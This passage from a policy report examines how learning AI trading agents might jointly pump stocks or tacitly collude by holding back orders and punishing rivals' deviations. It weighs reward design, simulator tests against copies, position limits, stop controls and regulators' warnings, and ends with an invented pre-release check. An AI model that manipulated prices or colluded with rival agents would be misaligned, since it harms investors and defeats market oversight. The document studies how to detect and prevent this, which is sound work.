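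Charges can therefore work only through the people who choose the agent's goal, test it and read its results, and rules based on intent may discourage those people from testing. Thorough tests create documents that a prosecutor can use, while a developer who tests little can truthfully say that he knew nothing. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they would have to distinguish it from ordinary carelessness, which is hard without an industry standard for what firms should test.

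A supervisor that can't bring a charge could still write to firm A, describing the pattern in the $10 stock and including the results of any reruns. If the agent did the same thing again, the firm could no longer claim ignorance, and a prosecutor would at least have evidence that it knew. Such a letter costs far less than a trial and requires no proof of intent. But it would have to describe the conduct precisely, because a firm that retrains its agent could argue that the new version does something else.

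## Preventing coordinated manipulation before it starts

It is possible to prevent a joint pump and dump without proving intent. A firm can change what its agent learns to pursue, an exchange can change how the stock trades, and a supervisor can test several firms' agents together. But a measure against one kind of coordination can make another kind easier.

### What a firm rewards its agent for

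In the invented case, each agent bought 5,000 shares for about $52,500 and sold them for about $62,500. If the firm had calculated rewards by crediting each sale at no more than its own estimate of $10 a share, each agent would have received a loss of about $2,500 as its reward and learned to avoid the trade.

None of the simulations described earlier tested such a reward. The reward would also discourage some honest trades, because a stock can rise for good reasons before the firm updates its estimate. That estimate may already be poor for a small company that few analysts follow.

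A firm could instead make the agent value only current profit. Pumps and price wars both lose money before they make any, so such an agent would have little reason to start either. But it could still hold back because of over-pruning bias, as Tran and Yu's Q-learners did, so the firm would also have to correct the agent's learning rule. A short horizon also makes an agent bad at legitimate tasks that take several days, such as selling a large holding at low trading cost.

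In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asks whether trading agents' goals could include public policy objectives. A penalty for moving the price is an obvious candidate, but it could easily backfire. On a day when the $10 stock is worth $11, two competing agents each order 3,536 shares. If each firm fined its agent half of what the agent's own price impact already costs it, both would order 2,652, exactly what each would order in a cartel. A penalty would have to apply only to moves away from fundamental value, which again requires a good estimate of that value.

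### Testing against copies and rivals

A test on historical prices can't reveal a pump, so the firm needs a simulator in which orders move the price and some investors chase trends. The firm should run the agent alone, with a copy of itself, and with differently built agents. Running it alone shows whether it manipulates without help, and a copy is the easiest partner for it to coordinate with.

The computing needed to test trading agents in a simulated market costs little. The largest experiments by Dou and colleagues took up to 2,400 hours of processor time, which would cost $120 at 5 cents an hour. Building realistic simulations of traders who chase trends costs far more, and a firm that gets their behavior wrong may approve an agent that pumps prices in the real market.

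A firm can't test its agent against its rivals' agents because it can't obtain them. EU law already requires exchanges to provide environments where members can test their algorithms, and an exchange could use one to run two firms' agents against each other without showing either firm the other's code. The exchange would have to switch off learning during the test, or the agents would be trained together, which normally doesn't happen when firms develop them separately.

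A firm might stop its agent from learning once it trades live, and retrain it only at fixed intervals. The live agent would then be the one the firm tested, and it could not gradually adapt to a rival. It would also adjust more slowly when the market changes, but this may matter little in a thinly traded stock, where the agent gets too few trades to learn much anyway.

### Position limits, stop controls and records

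A position limit works well against a pump. If followers buy two shares for every share the agents buy, the agents' joint profit grows with the square of their holdings. The two agents made $20,000 with 5,000 shares each, but would have made only $5,000 with 2,500 each.

However, agents can hold back their orders without taking a large position, and a tight position limit can even enforce that restraint. If an exchange capped both firms at 2,650 shares, neither could stop holding back and order more on a day when the stock is worth $11, and each would expect to earn about $1,326 instead of the $1,179 it would earn under competition. A firm that sets its own limit has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its limit should be low enough to make a pump unattractive but higher than what the agent would order on ordinary news.

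A stop control lets staff cancel an agent's orders and prevent new ones. It works best on fast, obvious faults. With a slow pump, staff must first decide that something is wrong, and by then the agent may hold thousands of shares. If both firms stopped their agents at the peak of $13 and sold all 10,000 shares at once, they would push the price down by $1. A better control would stop the buying immediately and have a person supervise the sale.

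Records let a firm rerun an agent after a suspicious trade, although they do not block any mechanism of manipulation. They are also cheap to store. A Q-table with 46,500 entries takes up less than half a megabyte, so a copy for every trading day over five years would fit on a memory stick. A language model with 600 million parameters takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, or 1.5 terabytes for daily copies over the same period. The firm would also need to save each day's market data, prompts and random draws.

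A firm should name a manager to approve each release of a trading agent and review its profits, so that the manager can't easily claim later not to have known how the agent made them. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England warned in May 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible for their algorithms, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* Managers usually fail at this by approving releases without reading the results, so the firm should make the manager record why the agent's most profitable trades made money.

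### Duties firms already have

The US SEC's 2010 market access rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. These brokers must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like errors. They must keep the controls under their own authority, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

The SEC's market access rule was meant to catch errors like the one at Knight Capital, the subject of the first case under the rule. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC later fined it $12 million. A learning agent that buys 500 shares a day for ten days would pass the controls the rule requires, because each order is small, affordable and intended.

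EU law requires more. Under MiFID II, the main EU directive on securities trading, a firm's algorithms must not contribute to a disorderly market or serve any purpose that breaks the market abuse rules. The detailed rules require testing before release, limits on a new algorithm's positions, a function that cancels all orders at once, and automated surveillance for manipulation. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update.

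These duties cover learning agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that algorithmic trading includes almost any trading in which a program decides some aspect of an order other than where to send it. But the rules don't explicitly require a firm to test its agent against a rival's or to look for profits that depend on trend-chasers, so a firm can meet the testing requirement by showing that its agent doesn't malfunction.

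In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued guidance to the national authorities that apply these rules. ESMA (2026) says the guidance covers the areas where those authorities had diverged, including controls on orders, governance, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems, and also touches on AI. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it.

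ESMA's briefing on algorithmic trading draws partly on a review that followed a flash crash in Nordic shares, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of it, but the trader could override the remaining warnings, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The briefing therefore distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which a person can override.

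A supervisor could apply the outsourcing guidance more directly to coordination. If several firms rent an agent from the same vendor, each firm should know how the vendor tested it and whether updates reach all customers at once. The vendor can test copies of its agent against each other, which its customers often cannot do.

### Changing how the market works

An exchange can change the conditions for coordination without knowing which traders use learning agents, but several of its options make one of the two kinds of conduct harder and the other easier.

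| Measure | Effect on a joint pump and dump | Effect on joint restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Stop a fast pump but miss a slow one | Little effect |
| Smaller tick size | Little effect | Makes it more profitable for market makers to undercut each other |
| Batch auctions | Can remove the race to sell, which helps the agents | Give agents fewer prices to learn from |
| Less trading data | Gives trend-chasers less to follow | Makes rivals harder to monitor |
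| More traders who bet against price moves | Lower the peak | Can make rivals easier to monitor |

US rules pause trading in most small listed shares priced above $3 if the price moves about 10 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds. The invented stock rose by less than 3 per cent a day, so it would never have triggered a pause. An exchange could add a slower trigger, such as a rise of 30 per cent in two weeks without news. But noise alone would cause such a rise in about one in 35 two-week periods, so an exchange with 500 such stocks would pause trading in one of them about 370 times a year. It would be better for the exchange to respond to the trigger by asking the company for news and starting a review.

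Tick size matters mainly for agents that act as market makers. Suppose two of them share incoming orders equally and each earns 5 cents a share. On 1,000 shares, each makes $25. If one improves its price by 1 cent and takes all the orders, it makes $40. With a tick of 2.5 cents, it would make only $25, so it would have no reason to compete. EU rules set larger ticks for shares that trade less often, which may weaken competition in stocks that already have few market makers. Very small ticks also discourage traders from posting orders, because others can jump ahead by improving the price only slightly. In the simulations that Lillo and Macrì reviewed, tick size also affected coordination, but those simulations are too simple to show what the right size would be for a particular stock.

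In a batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a while and executes them together at one price. Several exchanges already trade their thinnest shares this way, once or a few times a day. Economists have also proposed frequent batch auctions for busy stocks, to end the race to trade a few microseconds before others. But batch auctions can make a joint pump easier to finish, because neither agent can sell just ahead of the other if both must sell in the same auction. An exchange that introduces batch auctions in a stock with many trend-chasers should therefore watch more closely for pumps.

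In simulations, hiding the last price from the agents had the strongest effect, cutting the profit index in the quiet market of Dou and colleagues from about 0.75 to zero. Longer price histories and data on past orders raised the index. Exchanges can't hide the last price, because investors need it to trade and the public needs it to value companies, but they can avoid revealing who traded. Anonymous trading is a sensible default because agents find it harder to punish a defector when they can't see each other's orders. Its main drawback is that honest investors can't check who is on the other side of a trade.

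One remedy for bubbles is to attract investors who sell when a price rises too far, which sharply lowered the peak in the earlier example based on De Long's model. But these investors also make prices clearer, which helps price triggers work. Attracting them could therefore make a stock safer from bubbles but more exposed to joint restraint. For most thin stocks the remedy is still worthwhile, because a bubble costs its followers far more than restraint costs other traders, and prices in such stocks are usually too noisy for price triggers anyway.

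The best evidence for prevention from a live market comes from Polymarket, where most signs of manipulation disappeared after it switched to settling contracts on an average price. An exchange can make the same change wherever a contract's payout depends on a thinly traded price. The change removes only the motive to manipulate that comes from the contract, so it doesn't deter agents that profit when other traders follow their trades.

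### What central banks are watching

Only a supervisor can see many firms at once. Central banks have recently said the most about trading agents, and their main worry is that the agents will all sell in a crisis.

In her speech, for example, Breeden warns that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, especially if their goals drift from the original ones or from public policy. She says trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also doubts that a person could approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read the speech as a possible shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

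The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to study herding in simulations. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some portfolio managers are language models and others follow fixed rules. Researchers will compare how the two kinds of manager interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. An outline of the work, also titled *Project Logos*, adds that they will examine behaviour under stress and explore interventions. The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not published results.

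Supervisors could extend a simulator like this one to test for manipulation, since correlated portfolios are not evidence of it. They would need to add thinly traded stocks in which each order moves the price, trend-chasing investors, and a deviation test. They would also need firms' actual agents, or close copies, because a general-purpose language model with the supervisor's own prompt may behave quite differently from the agent a firm has built on the same model.

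Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Four days later, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr named collusion and market manipulation among the risks of AI in trading, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Neither warning was based on a known case in live markets.

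The committee's own assessment later that month was more general. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, individually or in groups, and links this mainly to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee sees only limited use of agents in systemically important functions and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

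Business Quarter reports that, in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80 per cent of firms answering the full survey used agents to support human decisions, 22 per cent used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) puts the number of full responses at 105, so 2 per cent is about two firms. The figures cover agents of every kind, not just those that trade, and describe only the firms that took part.

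According to Breeden's speech, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators across the largest economies, opened a consultation on 10 June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter reports that there are 12 practices, on subjects including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These subjects all concern what happens inside a firm, so a firm could follow the practices perfectly and still own an agent that coordinates with a rival's.

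Central banks are also poorly placed to deal with the hypothetical case, because a bubble in one $10 stock doesn't threaten the financial system. Securities regulators and exchanges are responsible for such cases. If they rely on central banks' simulations, they may have good tests for herding but none for manipulation.

### Registers and market-wide stops

A register would record which models and versions each firm uses, and which vendors supply them. In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must already tell their regulator, so a regulator could build a register by asking them for more detail. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes mandatory registration for AI agents that use the financial system.

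A register of the models behind trading agents would be most useful after an alert, when a supervisor wants to check quickly whether two firms share a vendor. It would predict coordination poorly, since agents on the same model can behave differently and agents on different models can behave alike. It would also become outdated with every retraining and omit individuals who run undisclosed agents. A regulator would have to keep it confidential, because a trader who knew which model dominated a stock could try to exploit that model's trading patterns.

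Breeden raises the possibility of stop mechanisms that would limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. US share markets already halt trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called in September for an AI kill switch in advance of regulation.

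A general halt would do nothing about a slow pump in a small stock. A switch that stopped only AI agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from them. If agents provide most of the bids in a thin stock, stopping them could also leave investors who need to sell with few or no buyers. Agents that can predict the stop may rush to sell before it comes, as traders sometimes do when a price nears the level that triggers a halt.

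The Bank Underground post suggests a different kind of switch, which cuts an agent off from payment networks. Brokers offer more precise control over trading agents. A supervisor that suspects firm A's agent could ask the firm's broker to block the agent's new purchases but allow sales, without affecting anyone else.

### Whether different models would help

If shared models make agents act alike, supervisors could encourage firms to use different ones, which should reduce herding. In the forecasting study by Begin and colleagues, mixing models lowered the correlation between agents' errors from 0.68 to 0.40. If orders in the $10 stock had the same correlations, the typical effect of ten agents on the price would fall by about a fifth, from about 84 cents to 68 cents.

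The evidence that mixing models disrupts collusion is weaker, since it did so in some simulations but not in others. Punishment works as long as each agent reacts to the other's trades, and two differently built agents can both learn to do that. Using different learning rules may matter more than using different brands, because it can keep the agents from sharing a bias such as over-pruning.

A quota on each model would force some firms to use a worse one, and developers that use similar final training could still produce similar agents. It would be more useful for supervisors to measure whether agents place similar orders in the same test, and ask for changes where they do.

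### Whether new rules are premature

Regulators have serious reasons to wait. No authority has confirmed that learning agents have manipulated a live market together, and the simulations leave out much of what happens on a real exchange. A rule written for Q-learners could soon be out of date. A costly rule could also drive away the firms that make trading in thin markets possible.

Regulators' positions give this view some support. According to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that he saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time and that the Bank of England's job was to monitor. A year later, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the same committee that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers over AI and would first make full use of those it had, according to Legal 500.

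In January 2026 the committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected the description and pointed to its testing, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. But that testing focuses on herding, so it would not reveal whether agents were colluding.

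The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that collusion is rare, because nobody has been able to look for one. Supervisors do not know which firms use learning agents, and many firms may not keep the copies of their agents needed to rerun them. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that produce evidence. Requiring firms to save their agents, test them against copies of themselves and report surprising results costs little and would be useful even if collusion proved rare. Measures that restrict trading for everyone, such as changing tick sizes or capping positions, can wait for better evidence about the market concerned.

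Incident reporting may be the first preventive measure to arrive. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. It would be useful for the regulator to hear about an agent that learned to pump a stock in a firm's simulator, but the firm might not regard a test that caught the problem as an incident. The regulator would need to state explicitly that such cases must be reported, and might have to promise not to use the reports as evidence of intent.

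### Checking one agent before release

Suppose firm A has built a new planning agent for the $10 stock, and its trading desk asks for a position limit of 20,000 shares. The firm first compares what the agent could earn from a pump with what it expects the agent to earn from honest trading.

Buying 20,000 shares would raise the price by $2 and cost about $220,000. If followers bought two shares for every one the agent bought, the agent would make $80,000. Trading on news should earn about $1,179 a day, or $11,800 over two weeks. Pumping the price this way would pay almost seven times as much, so an agent that learns from profit has a strong incentive to learn to do it.

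The firm therefore cuts the limit to 5,000 shares. A pump would then earn $5,000 if the agent acted alone, or $10,000 if a similar rival did the same. The lower limit also prevents the agent from trading as much as a competitor should when news changes the stock's value by more than about $1.41, which happens on roughly one day in six. The firm accepts this restriction but doesn't set a much tighter limit, because that would force the agent to hold back on ordinary days as well.

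Next, the firm tests the agent in a simulator. The results below are invented, like the case itself.

| Test | Required result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in a week without news, with and without trend-chasers | Differ by less than 200 | 4,600 and 100 | 180 and 100 |
| Order against a copy when the stock is worth $11 | At least 3,400 shares | 2,900 | 3,480 |
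| Copy's extra order after a forced deviation | Less than 100 shares | 10 | 15 |

The first version of the agent fails two of the three tests. It buys without news only when trend-chasers are present, so it has learned to sell to them. It also holds back when trading against a copy of itself, but the copy does not punish deviations, which suggests a learning bias. The developers stop rewarding the agent for sales above the desk's estimate of value and correct the learning rule. They then repeat all three tests, because an agent that learns better might also have learned to punish deviations.

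The firm tests the revised version against agents from a separate team, and varies the trend-chasers so that they buy anywhere from one to three shares for each share the agent buys. The agent passes, never pumping the price in 300 simulated two-week periods, so the firm can be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in less than about 1 per cent of such periods. In one stock, that means at most about one pump every four years. In 50 stocks, the same rate could mean 13 pumps a year, and the firm would need about 3,900 runs without a pump to be equally confident of fewer than one a year.

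The named manager approves the agent for this stock only, with a limit of 5,000 shares and no learning between monthly updates. Staff save a copy of the agent at every update and keep all logs. If the agent buys more than 2,000 shares in a week without news, the system blocks further purchases and a person decides how to sell. After three months, the manager compares the followers' real behaviour with their behaviour in the simulator. If the followers bought four shares for each one the agent bought, which is outside the range the firm tested, the approval lapses until the developers rerun the tests.
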